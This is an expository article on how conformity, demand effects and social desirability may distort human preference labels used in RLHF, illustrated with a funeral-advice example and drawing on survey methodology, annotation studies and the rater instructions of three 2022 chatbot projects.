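# Conformity and demand effects among human raters in preference-feedback data

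## What can a rater's preference label record?

Developers first train a chatbot as a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict which words are likely to follow a given text. A base model reproduces whatever is common in its training text, including insults and falsehoods, so developers then adjust it using human judgments. The dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which paid raters compare answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they picked. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method to economics, philosophy and optimal control. RLHF is most useful where nobody can check an answer against a key, as with the tone of a condolence letter or the question of who is right in a family quarrel.

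A rater's choice on a moral question is hard to interpret because it may express the rater's own view or a guess about what the employer, other raters or society at large would approve of. Few experiments have tested this directly with preference raters. Most of the evidence comes from survey respondents, laboratory subjects and people who label other kinds of data, and it applies only partly to preference raters.

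### From a click to a score

A preference label records which of two answers a rater marked as better after reading both. A language model writes the answers in response to the same prompt, a message a user might send. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the usual next steps. If several raters judged the same answers, the developer combines their choices, for example by majority. The developer then uses the labels to train a reward model, a second model that scores any answer. Finally, fine-tuning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for changing too much from the original model. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly from the labels, so they are also affected by whatever the labels contain.

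A preference label leaves out much of a rater's judgment. Lambert describes an early Anthropic interface on which raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly favoring one answer to strongly favoring the other. The scale had no midpoint, so raters had to choose a side even when they found the answers equally good. Training then used only which answer they favored, not how strongly. A label also records only that one answer seemed better than the other, so both may be bad.

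The step from choices to scores usually relies on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,A)$ for the score of answer A to prompt $x$. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

Only the difference between the two scores matters, since adding ten points to both leaves the probability where it was. Suppose that a hundred raters compare A and B, and seventy choose A. Training looks for the scores that make the observed labels most probable, and for a single pair of answers those are the scores at which the formula gives 0.7. Dividing the probability of A by the probability of B leaves

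$$e^{r(x,A)-r(x,B)}=\frac{0.7}{0.3}=\frac{7}{3},\qquad r(x,A)-r(x,B)=\ln\frac{7}{3}\approx 0.85$$

An even split gives a difference of zero, and a 90:10 split gives about 2.2. Real datasets rarely have a hundred labels for one pair; about three is common in large labelling projects, so the reward model's estimate also depends on labels for similar pairs. If the developer takes a majority vote first, the reward model is trained on the 70:30 split as if it were unanimous.

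The formula does not include the rater's reason for a click. If seventy of a hundred raters choose A, the difference in scores is 0.85 whether they choose it out of conviction or caution. Now suppose that seventy privately favour A, but forty of them click B because they think B is the approved answer. The split becomes 30:70 and the difference becomes −0.85. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert says the single score has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone and length with the effects of the rater's psychology and culture and the interface on the screen. Lambert also lists as an open question whether raters follow their instructions or their own values.

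### The funeral question

A user writes that a parent has died after years without contact, and asks whether it is wrong to stay away from the funeral. Answer A says that staying away can be right. Answer B says that one should go. The rater comparing them privately prefers A but expects most people to approve of B. She also suspects that the developer wants a cautious answer, and she considers B more cautious because few people complain about being told to attend a funeral.

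Her click could record any of the following:

- her private moral judgment, meaning what she thinks is right when nobody else's approval is at stake, which would give A;
- the perceived norm, meaning what she believes most people approve of, which would give B;
- the developer's presumed wish, which on her guess would also give B;
- a wish to look good, which could go either way, since B suits someone who wants to seem dutiful and A suits someone who wants to seem broad-minded;
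- no settled view at all, if the rater in her chair had never thought about the matter until the screen asked. (In the experiments of *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), preference raters did not notice when someone had swapped their choices.)

If she clicks B, the developer cannot tell which of these produced the label. If the next rater clicks A, that label is no easier to interpret, because the rater may have guessed that the company likes answers that leave decisions to the user.

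*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists three assumptions behind the usual procedure: each person has a preference between the answers, the task captures it, and combining labels recovers the signal when raters disagree. The funeral rater meets the first assumption because she has a fairly clear preference. If she clicks B, the second assumption has failed, and no method of combining labels can recover a judgment she never entered.

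### Demand effects, conformity and the wish to look good

A demand effect is a change in people's answers caused by their inferring what the person running the study or task wants. The idea comes from laboratory psychology, where Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, argued that volunteers try to be a "good subject", which includes helping the study to succeed. They also try to work out the study's purpose from cues such as campus rumours, the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. For example, anyone who takes the same test before and after a treatment can infer that their score is expected to change. Orne called the sum of these cues demand characteristics.

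His pilot studies show how far subjects will cooperate. Subjects received a stack of about 2,000 sheets, each requiring 224 additions, and were told only to keep working until the experimenter returned. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, before the subjects did. Other subjects had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next, and they also continued for hours. These informal trials, with three or four people per group, show compliance with instructions, which is a weaker effect than changing one's opinions to please someone.

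Orne's account gives two further reasons why demand effects are hard to detect. He thought the response was largely nonconscious, so a rater may sincerely deny having guessed anything and still have responded to the cues. He also suspected that very obvious cues backfire, because subjects who see exactly what the experimenter hopes for try especially hard to be honest. His account of how subjects guess the experimenter's aim applies to raters more readily than his account of why they cooperate. Orne's students wanted science to do well, whereas a rater has a wage to protect and may not care whether the company's model improves.

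Conformity is changing one's answers towards those that other people give or are expected to give. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) introduced the standard distinction between two kinds of influence. Normative influence is pressure to meet someone's expectations in order to keep their good opinion. Informational influence is accepting what others think as evidence about what is true. A person under normative influence can give an answer she disbelieves, whereas under informational influence she comes to believe the answer, at least a little.

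Deutsch and Gerard's experiment tried to separate the two kinds of influence. The 101 subjects, psychology students at New York University, matched the length of a line to one of three others, an easy task, while the other participants seemed to agree on wrong answers in two-thirds of the trials. In one condition, the subject sat face to face with three accomplices of the experimenter. In another, partitions separated the subjects, who pressed buttons and saw the supposed answers of the others as lights on a panel. Subjects followed the group into an average of 7.08 errors face to face and 5.92 behind partitions, over two series of 18 judgments. People judging alone in Solomon Asch's earlier study, on which the experiment was based, made fewer than one error on average. Most of the effect therefore remained when answers were anonymous, and Deutsch and Gerard attributed it largely to informational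 influence. They also admitted that some subjects had not understood that their answers were anonymous, so it is uncertain exactly how much each kind of influence contributed.

Two variations changed the average much more than the partitions did. When the experimenter told partitioned subjects that they formed a team, and promised theatre tickets to the teams with the fewest errors, the average rose to 12.47, although following the others lost the team points. Seven of the fifteen subjects in that condition mentioned a sense of obligation to the others. When partitioned subjects wrote down their own answer before seeing anyone else's, and signed it for the experimenter to collect, the average fell to 1.38.

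Line length can be measured, but a judgment about a funeral can't be checked that way, so we can infer little from the figures about how large the effect would be among raters. The distinction still applies well to them. A rater who works alone doesn't see anyone else's label, so she can conform only to what she expects others to answer.

Social norms also depend on such expectations, according to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. Her *The Rules We Live By* defines a rule as a social norm in a population when enough people know that it applies to a kind of situation and prefer to follow it, provided they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it and may praise or blame them. They need not privately agree with the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes a person's own belief about what people ought to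 do from her belief about what others think they ought to do, and reports that often only the second affects behaviour.

People's own preferences can differ from what they believe others prefer across a whole population, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. All the landlords interviewed in Oregon in the early 1970s said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. If raters misjudge each other's views about funerals in the same way, most could privately favour A while believing that the majority favours B. If they then label according to what they think the majority prefers, their labels would teach the reward model a norm that few of them privately support.

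Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good, to others or to oneself. It overlaps with normative conformity, because agreeing with people is one way to earn their approval. But people can also look good by differing from the group, and they may give answers that support their self-image even when no one else will see them.

Small changes to the funeral case separate these influences. If the rater learned that the company values answers that leave the decision to the user, a demand effect would move her towards A, but her idea of what most people approve of would not change. If she instead believed that nobody, including the company, could ever trace a label to her, normative conformity should weaken, and so should the wish to impress others. Informational conformity should not weaken, because other people's opinions are evidence whether or not those people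 are watching. In the original case, though, all of these influences can push towards B together, and a dataset of clicks can't show how much each one contributed.

### Where the distortions enter

Survey researchers divide answering a question into four steps. People first understand the question (comprehension), then search their memory for relevant information (retrieval), form an answer (judgment), and fit it to the available options (response). They can go back a step or take shortcuts, and errors can occur at any step. In *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) apply these steps to labelling, reasoning that a labelling screen looks and works much like a web survey.

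At the comprehension step, the funeral rater has to decide what "better" means. If she thinks the question is which answer the company's product should give, she will sincerely choose B. A demand effect at this step involves no concealment, because she didn't think she was being asked for her own view.

In retrieval, a rater draws on whatever happens to come to mind, which may be an aunt's remarks about a cousin who missed a burial or the item on the screen a minute ago. Such context especially affects answers to opinion questions, since people often form the opinion when asked for it. Data workers showed a similar effect in one study cited by Eckman, Plank and Kreuter. Labellers flagged fewer tweets as hateful or offensive later in the sequence, although the study's design left the reason unclear.

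Informational conformity mainly affects a rater's judgment. She presumes that most people think one should go, reasons that she may be missing something, and changes her own view. Her label then records that view accurately, but what she presumes others think has helped shape it.

At the response step, a rater may have settled on A but click B. Survey respondents are known to edit a true answer when it would reveal something sensitive, and normative conformity, social desirability bias and a conscious wish to please the developer can all lead raters to do the same. Keeping answers secret could prevent this editing, but it wouldn't help a rater who had misread the question.

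Forced choices make the problem worse, because a rater with no preference needs some way to break the tie and can use the perceived norm. Many labelling tasks offer no "don't know" button. When one experiment gave the option to half of its labellers, fewer than three percent used it and the overall distribution of labels did not change. Nearly all of them may have had a view, or most people who are paid to judge may be reluctant to say that they cannot.

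Whether labellers edit their answers as survey respondents do is still an open question. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a short course for survey researchers, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) list social desirability bias first among the problems with survey answers, then ask whether labels have the same problems. They report that layout alone changed how labellers judged tweets. Across five versions of the screen, the share marked as offensive ranged from 52 to 59 percent, and the share marked as hate speech from 27 to 34 percent. This is good evidence that labels depend on how the task presents the question, but it does not show whether the labellers wanted anyone's approval.

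More labels cure some of these errors and leave others untouched. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as a measurement and split it into parts:

$$Y_{ijt}=\mu_j+\beta_j+\rho_i+\sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $Y_{ijt}$ is the label that rater $i$ gives item $j$ on occasion $t$, and $\mu_j$ is the item's true label. The term $\beta_j$ is error specific to the item, $\rho_i$ is the rater's stable tendency, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is temporary noise, such as the effect of tiredness. Chew and colleagues intend $\beta_j$ to capture error from difficult or ambiguous items, but it would also include a pull towards the approved answer that every rater feels on the funeral question. In a second version of their model, the true label may differ from rater to rater. That version suits a moral question better because the quantity of interest is the spread of private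 judgments, not one correct answer.

Individual quirks and tiredness largely cancel out over many raters, but a shared bias, an error in the same direction across raters, does not. If forty of the seventy raters who favour A click B, then among a thousand raters drawn from the same pool, about four hundred of the seven hundred who favour A will click B. The score difference will still be −0.85, with a narrower margin of error.

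## Whose judgment are raters asked to give?

Suppose the funeral rater privately prefers A but clicks B because she thinks other people and the developer want it. Whether that is a mistake depends on her instructions. She has misreported her view if the developer asked which answer she herself thinks is better. But if she was asked which answer best fits company policy, B is a sensible response, and a rater who clicked A out of conviction would be wrong. Judging how far conformity has distorted a set of labels therefore requires knowing whose judgment the developer wanted, which developers have often left unclear.

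### Three roles for a rater

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. In the extension model, they stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case. A rater should answer as she thinks the designers would, and designers who disagree with her label have no reason to keep it. In the evidence model, her label gives the designers a reason to change their minds, because she may know something they don't. The label can be evidence about a fact, such as whether a dosage is correct, or about what a community believes, such as whether people find a joke offensive.

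Under the authority model, raters have a say because of who they are. A random or representative group of the public can act as what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature", and the designers then have reason to follow the group's decisions even when they think those decisions are wrong. A lone rater lacks this authority, and a group has it only if the designers have agreed to grant it.

Each role needs different working arrangements. The table applies Coyne's recommendations to the funeral question, with wordings adapted from his examples. A gold label is an answer that the developer or vendor sets in advance to check raters.

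| Role | Question on the screen | Whom to hire | How to check the work | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which answer best fits company policy? | People who judge as the designers do | Gold labels; agreement between raters | Majority |
| Evidence about right and wrong | Given what you know, which answer is morally sounder? | People with relevant experience or good judgment | Agreement between raters | Usually majority |
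| Evidence about the community's view | Which answer would most people approve of? | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | As a representative of the community, which answer should the chatbot give? | A random, representative sample | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Unsettled; majority rule is a starting point |

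Agreement is a poor check in the last two rows because honest raters will disagree whenever the public does. If 70 percent of people favour A, two randomly chosen raters who report their own views will match with probability $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$. A developer who took that figure as a sign of careless work and dropped dissenting raters until it rose would remove the minority's opinion from the data.

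The funeral rater should choose differently depending on the row. As an extension of the designers, she should choose B, because she believes they want it. As a witness to right and wrong, she should choose A. As a representative, she should probably also choose A, although some representatives think they should put their constituents' views before their own.

The remaining row is harder because a developer can find out what a community thinks in two ways. One is to ask a representative sample of raters for their own views, which Coyne treats as the default. The other is to ask a second-order question, about what other people would answer. In the earlier example, seventy of a hundred raters privately favoured A, but forty of those seventy thought B was the approved answer. Asking all the raters for their own views gives a 70:30 split for A. Asking them what most people approve of gives 70:30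 for B, if the thirty who favour B also think most people agree with them. The second-order question then gives a false picture of the community, even though every rater answered honestly.

Coyne thinks the role that suits a question depends on what would make an answer to it correct. He recommends using raters as evidence about the community when the question is whether something is offensive, because he thinks community standards settle that. He recommends authority or extension where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard decides the matter. The funeral question could be treated either way. Someone who sees attendance as a custom will want to know what the community expects, but someone who thinks custom can be wrong will not accept a poll as the answer. A developer who writes instructions for such a question takes a position in moral philosophy, though they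 may not realize it.

Some roles also exclude each other. Designers who select raters for agreeing with them, and overrule them when they disagree, cannot claim that those raters speak independently for the public. But designers can adopt someone else's standard as their own policy. If they want the chatbot to follow community opinion, a rater whose role is to apply their judgment should report what she thinks the community believes.

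### Asking for beliefs or prescribing one

Researchers who label hate speech and other contested text use a similar distinction. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call labelling descriptive when it encourages raters to apply their own beliefs, and prescriptive when it asks them to apply one belief set out in the guidelines. A descriptive dataset works as a detailed survey of opinion. Röttger and colleagues advise dataset creators to choose one approach and document it.

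The choice between descriptive and prescriptive labelling depends on what the data are for. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives content moderation as a case for prescriptive labelling. A study of how people differ over what counts as hateful would need descriptive labelling. The distinction concerns the instructions, so it also applies to preference raters. Under descriptive instructions, the funeral rater should report her own view, not the norm she perceives. If she is given a prescriptive guideline such as "do not tell users what they owe their families", she should apply it even where it conflicts with the norm or her own view.

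A second-order question fits neither category well. It asks for the rater's own belief about other people, and no guideline specifies what that belief should be.

Even a dataset with clear guidelines may not show whether raters used them. *Let Guidelines Guide You (2024)* points out that raters usually keep no record of which guideline they applied to which item. It mentions one exception, an antisemitism project whose raters had to name the guideline behind each label. Without such a record, nobody can tell afterwards whether a rater chose a response by following the guidelines or by using their own judgment.

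### What three laboratories asked for in 2022

Three papers from 2022 describe in unusual detail what OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind told their raters. The papers are now dated, but they show how differently developers could set up what looked like the same task.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, comes closest to the extension model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about forty contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked model answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own, using a soft cutoff of 75 percent agreement. The researchers also scored candidates' replies to delicate prompts and asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they could identify sensitive speech for. Coyne objects that this last question is about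 independent knowledge, which has little use if raters are there to reproduce the designers' views.

Once hired, raters received detailed instructions and could ask about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They add that the raters' preferences depended partly on the instructions, on who gave them, and on being paid.

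The instructions could still be read in different ways. For the final evaluations, OpenAI told raters to check that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and in borderline cases to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. That test encourages raters to consult their own taste. Coyne notes that "harmless" could refer to company policy, the rater's own sense of harm or community standards. On a separate toxicity task, the middle score covered text that was slightly toxic "or could be considered toxic by some people", so the same score could reflect either a rater's own judgment or her guess about other people's.

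OpenAI also changed the priorities between phases, telling raters to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data but to give more weight to truth and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The same rater could therefore label the same pair of answers differently in the two phases without changing her mind. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that another instruction, to reward epistemic humility, taught the model to hedge too much. A rater who picked a hedged answer to the funeral question would have been following that instruction, whatever her own view.

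The raters who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. A second group, whom OpenAI hired from the same vendors without the screening test, agreed 77.3 percent of the time. Selecting people who agreed with the researchers did not visibly make them agree more with one another, though Ouyang and colleagues did not design the comparison to test this. To save money, they had only one rater judge most comparisons, so there was usually no second judgment to combine with the first.

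Raters marked about 1.1 percent of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model as requesting a moral judgment and 7.7 percent as requesting opinions. Moral views can still affect the choice between two pieces of advice, but InstructGPT's agreement figures mostly describe other kinds of judgment.

Anthropic's researchers gave raters more freedom. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) write that for the most part they "let our crowdworkers interpret" helpfulness and harmlessness "as they see fit". In the helpfulness task, raters talked with a model and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. Raters in the helpfulness task were judging answers to their own requests, while OpenAI's raters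 mostly had to infer what a stranger had meant.

Anthropic's researchers looked at the roughly twenty people who had produced about 80 percent of the data and decided whom to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. They conjectured that people who write well also judge well. They did not filter raters by agreement, and when they later compared labels on about 320 examples, researchers and raters agreed only about 63 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent by chance.

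So the raters were not simply reproducing the researchers' judgments, but they may not have been reporting private moral judgments either. Inattention or different ideas of what "helpful" means would also lower their agreement with the researchers. The largest reward model matched the researchers' judgments slightly more often than the raters did, possibly because training on many labels averages out individual quirks.

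Bai and colleagues also had raters review each other's choices, but they found agreement a poor guide to the quality of a conversation. People who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. Raters who asked about estranged parents would presumably get lower scores too.

The raters' freedom also had limits. Anthropic's longer instructions included worked examples that marked one reply as great and another as terrible. They required the assistant to be polite, never to condone obviously bad or illegal behaviour, and, on sensitive questions, to be especially humble and encourage people to seek expert advice. A rater who had read them had a reason to favour a reply that referred the mourner to a counsellor, even if she thought the question had a plain answer. The researchers also discussed difficult cases with a select group of raters on Slack. Coyne classes this dataset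 under the evidence model but thinks the Slack channel diluted the raters' judgments with the designers' own.

Although the scale had no midpoint, raters could still indicate that they had no preference. The instructions told them to click near the middle when two replies were equally good or bad, and the researchers discarded comparisons marked with the weakest preference. The reward model should therefore have been trained on fewer forced guesses than the scale alone would suggest.

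In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules for DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, including bans on threats and financial advice. In one task, a rater saw a single rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and then judged whether it had. In another, raters chose the best of several replies, and their own preferences could still influence their choice.

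The rule task depends less on a rater's own morality. One rule forbade Sparrow to claim opinions, and a rater could decide whether "I think you should go" broke it without having any view about funerals. But some rules refer to what other people think. Raters had to judge whether statements "could be considered harmful", or endorsed "views commonly considered to be conspiracy theories". A rater who found a remark harmless but knew that many people would disagree had good grounds for marking a violation. For those rules, reporting the perceived norm was at least part of what raters were asked to do.

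Coyne puts Sparrow under the evidence model, since whether a reply offers financial advice looks like an objective matter. But DeepMind trained and screened its raters on its own reading of the rules, which fits the extension model better. It recruited native English speakers in the UK with at least an undergraduate degree. They completed five to ten practice tasks and saw the researchers' correct answer and an explanation after each. For rule judgments and preference choices, Glaese and colleagues then used data only from raters who passed at least 75 percent of a set of comprehension checks, which served as gold labels.

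Raters agreed more when they judged conversations against specific rules than against a general one. Glaese and colleagues collected 1,078 conversations and had two raters judge each one against each rule. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For the same conversations, alpha was 0.53 on whether a reply had broken any of the specific harm rules and 0.37 on whether it had broken a single general rule against harmful statements. Raters may have understood the specific questions better, or those questions may have left less room for moral differences. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. At least 19 of the 566 conversations aimed at the general rule also contained harms that none of the specific rules covered.

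Sparrow's raters agreed 67 percent of the time, excluding ties, on the ordinary choice among three replies. That figure is not directly comparable to the other two laboratories' results, because OpenAI measured agreement among raters ranking several answers, and Anthropic's 63 percent is the rate of agreement between raters and researchers on pairs of answers.

In the Sparrow project, some raters who had to provoke the chatbot commented that they did not believe the nasty things they had typed. DeepMind then revised the instructions to tell raters that it understood this. These raters evidently cared what the researchers thought of them, though a few comments can't show how common the worry was.

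### Written principles, AI graders and the raters who remain

Since then, developers have handed some of this work to models. An AI grader reads the answers and picks one. Coyne calls this a major new trend, partly because it costs much less than human feedback. It is harder to establish how OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta divided moral questions between people and models in 2025 and 2026. Their 2022 papers are too old to show this, and the more recent examples below come from research projects and a Polish consortium.

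*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2024)* includes a prompt that tells an AI grader to consider a response carefully and "use your overall judgement" about whether it is harmful. Anthropic had given its human raters almost the same words. Another prompt in the paper tells the grader to predict which of two answers Reddit readers would be more likely to upvote. The first prompt asks for the grader's own judgment and the second asks for a prediction of other people's, a distinction that many instructions to human raters have left unclear.

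In constitutional AI, the designers write down principles and a model applies them to answers. In Coyne's view, the designers extend their own judgment by choosing the principles, while the model interprets them using what it learned from its training text, so public norms may enter the feedback without any human rater. In a variant, Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group chosen to be representative picks the principles, and the model then extends that group's judgment.

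*From Constitutions to Control (2026)* gives an example of such grading. The researchers give a model Anthropic's complete published constitution for Claude and ask it which of several responses best follows the constitution's principles. In another step, a model grades every response against a rubric, a list of criteria with a scale for each, which the researchers derived from the constitution and other sources. They can also adjust each criterion's weight. If the funeral question went through this procedure, no rater would have to give her own opinion of it. The moral choices would lie in the wording of the constitution, the weights, and the model's interpretation of both. This is a research method, and it does not establish how Anthropic trains Claude.

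Some recent projects still have people make sensitive judgments, but the developer may choose those people with special care. The consortium behind *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, began collecting preference labels from its own members and outside contractors in September 2024. All raters went through a calibration phase. The consortium reserved prompts on controversial, toxic or adversarial topics for raters affiliated with NASK, a Polish research institute that had also prepared the contractors' qualification test. These raters had extra training in ethics and safety. This protected other raters from distressing material, but it also left the most contested questions to a small group whose labels are poor evidence of what the Polish public thinks. That would not matter to a developer following the extension model.

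Some developers may be collecting judgments from users who were not hired as raters. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show a ChatGPT screen that asks a user to choose between two responses, and they presume that OpenAI will use such choices to train a reward model. The user is not paid to choose and has usually asked the question herself. She also has no instructions, so her choice may reflect which answer she liked, found more useful or thinks ChatGPT ought to give.

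Human choices can also help to write the rubrics. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation (2026)*, sixteen raters compared pairs of research reports on four dimensions. The raters were calibrated to understand the dimensions in the same way, but the researchers deliberately set no weights, to learn how people trade one quality against another. The instructions are therefore prescriptive about what the dimensions mean but descriptive about which matter most. Research reports raise few moral questions, but the same division would work for the funeral answers. A developer could define "respects the user's choice" and "takes family duties seriously", and let each rater decide which matters more.

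Each rater in that project also wrote one to three sentences giving the main reason for the choice. The researchers used these notes for auditing and quality control, not for training. If the funeral rater were willing to write "most people would expect you to go," an auditor could see that she had considered other people's expectations, which her click on B would not show.

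## Do raters guess what the people paying them want?

Few projects ask raters to write down their reasons, so the most direct evidence on whether they guess at a client's wishes comes from researchers who watched them work. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) describes several weeks of fieldwork at two firms in Buenos Aires and Sofia that label images for outside clients. Its 24 interviews also include managers at firms in Iraq, Kenya and India, and staff at a Berlin company that buys labelled images. The Buenos Aires firm paid raters the legal minimum wage, which was then $1.70 an hour, and the Sofia firm paid refugees and migrants mostly by the picture.

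### Guessing where the instructions run out

The clearest case of raters guessing what a client wanted came from a job with hardly any instructions. A large company had given several labelling firms the same camera footage of a petrol station and planned to hire whichever did best. The team in Buenos Aires had to count the vehicles and invent the categories. They began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, and soon had to decide whether an SUV was a car and whether an ambulance needed its own category. Several worried that they didn't know what the client expected. The team's quality analyst told the researchers, "We try to guess what the client would value the most."

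A reviewer on the same team recalled an earlier project where she felt sure of her interpretation until the client rejected it. She then concluded that she had been wrong all along. She took the client's opinion as evidence of the right answer, which is informational influence. She doesn't seem to have been hiding a private view to keep the client happy.

Most jobs came with clear instructions that left raters little to guess. One client of the Sofia firm wanted raters to outline the damage in photographs of cars, and sent step-by-step directions with example pictures. When raters drew the outlines inconsistently, the project's coordinator called them into the office and went through the pictures with them. The firm's founder valued these "alignment meetings" because, in her experience, bad labels came more from people interpreting the same picture differently than from laziness. The coordinator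 did not know what the labels were for and said he didn't ask.

Another client asked raters to label the age group, sex and ethnicity of people in snapshots, with seven ethnic labels to choose from. The interviewer thought this would be hard, but the raters called it easy, and the coordinator could not remember anyone asking him a question about it. The raters may have found the client's categories natural, as Miceli and colleagues believe, or they may have learned that nobody wanted to discuss them. The interviews are weak evidence on this point because many of the raters in Sofia spoke limited English and some gave simplified answers.

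At both firms, a rater with a doubt usually took it to a reviewer, who could pass it to a team leader, then to a quality analyst and finally to the client. Raters less often settled doubts among themselves. When Miceli and colleagues asked what quality meant, people at both firms said, in various ways, that it meant doing what the client expects. The researchers chose the firms for their clear hierarchies, so their findings can't show how common this arrangement is.

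Interviews from India suggest why a rater would care about correctly guessing what the client wants. For *Whose AI Dream?*, Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) interviewed 25 raters, ten industry experts and twelve engineers and other users of labelled data. The raters had salaried jobs, but contracts typically lasted 12 to 18 months, several layers of staff checked their work, and firms raised the daily target as soon as people could meet it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the interests and priorities of people higher up dictated the work. The interviews are evidence of pressure to satisfy the client, but they don't establish that raters changed any label they believed in.

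Most of the Indian raters labelled images and video for the car industry, and neither team interviewed people who compare chatbot answers. Deciding where a dent ends is also different from deciding whether a son should attend a funeral. Preference labelling does have something like the chain of referral, since OpenAI and Anthropic both ran chat channels where raters could discuss hard cases with researchers. But a rater comparing two answers about a funeral probably has no guideline on funerals, and she may not think the case odd enough to ask about. In that case, her position is more like the petrol station team's than that of the people outlining dents.

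### Examples, checklists and numbers on the screen

Fieldwork can show that raters think about the client, but not how much this changes their labels. Some experiments and dataset comparisons come closer to measuring that effect.

In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets of questions for testing language models, written by paid workers who had read instructions with a few examples. For each dataset, the researchers found the most common wording pattern in the examples and counted how often it appeared in the workers' questions. On average, the pattern appeared in 72.7 percent of the examples and 60.5 percent of the questions. In one dataset about how long events last, all three examples began with "how long", and so did 87.6 percent of the test questions.

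Some of that resemblance would occur without the examples, because "how long" is the obvious way to ask about duration. To isolate the examples' effect, Parmar and colleagues had graduate students write questions for two of the tasks, with or without examples. "How long" appeared in 68 percent of the duration questions written with examples and 38 percent of those written without. For the other task, "what is the name" appeared in 32 percent of questions written with examples and 8 percent of those written without. Only ten people took part, so these figures are rough, but the direction of the difference matches the larger comparison.

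These people were writing, and a writer short of ideas may copy an example simply because it is there. Someone choosing between two finished answers has less need to copy. Still, examples can teach a rater what a good answer looks like, and Anthropic's longer instructions in 2022 included replies marked as great or terrible. If all the great replies send the user to a counsellor, a rater may conclude that the company prefers replies that do this, even if whoever wrote the examples didn't intend that.

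For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo recruited two groups through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, to rate chatbot answers. One group scored each answer from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The other first checked it for a list of errors, such as repetition, false statements and refusals of reasonable requests, and then gave an overall score. In almost every case, the errors correlated more strongly with the second group's overall scores than with the first group's. Hosking and colleagues call this priming, meaning that checking for the listed errors led raters to give them more weight in the overall score.

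Raters were also instructed to mention any unlisted factors that had helped them decide, which seems to imply that the listed ones should count. A rater could reasonably take the list as the researchers' idea of quality.

One problem with this comparison is that the same people marked the errors and gave the second set of scores. Someone who disliked an answer for another reason might score it low and also be quicker to see errors in it, which would raise the correlation even without priming. Hosking and colleagues found signs of such spillover elsewhere in their data, where raters marked an answer as less factual when it had been written for a different request, although its facts were no worse. The checklist probably did shift what people paid attention to, but we can't tell from the correlations by how much.

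Average scores across the four models and the human-written reference texts barely differed, at about 3.65 without the checklist and 3.59 with it. But preference labels depend on which answer scores higher, and the two groups of raters disagreed about which model was best. Those who had not used the checklist put Falcon 40B slightly ahead of MPT 30B (3.79 to 3.76), while those who had used it put MPT ahead (3.77 to 3.66), though gaps this small could be chance.

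Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, deliberately changed the preference labels people gave. Participants compared short paths through a computer game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains fifty for reaching its goal. They could prefer a path for the points it had already earned or for the quality of the driving decisions, and these can conflict. Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the goal. One path takes three moves, collects a coin and ends five moves away, so it has earned −2 so far and can finish with 43. Another takes three moves straight towards the goal, so it has earned −3 so far and can finish with 44. Someone judging by points so far would prefer the first path, even though the second shows better decisions.

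The researchers tested whether they could get people to judge by whichever standard a training algorithm assumed. In one experiment, 39 people saw the points earned so far beside each path, 43 saw the loss from any bad decisions (known as regret), and 42 saw no number. Nobody told the participants to use the numbers, but the labels from each group that saw one followed the displayed standard more closely than the labels from the group that saw none.

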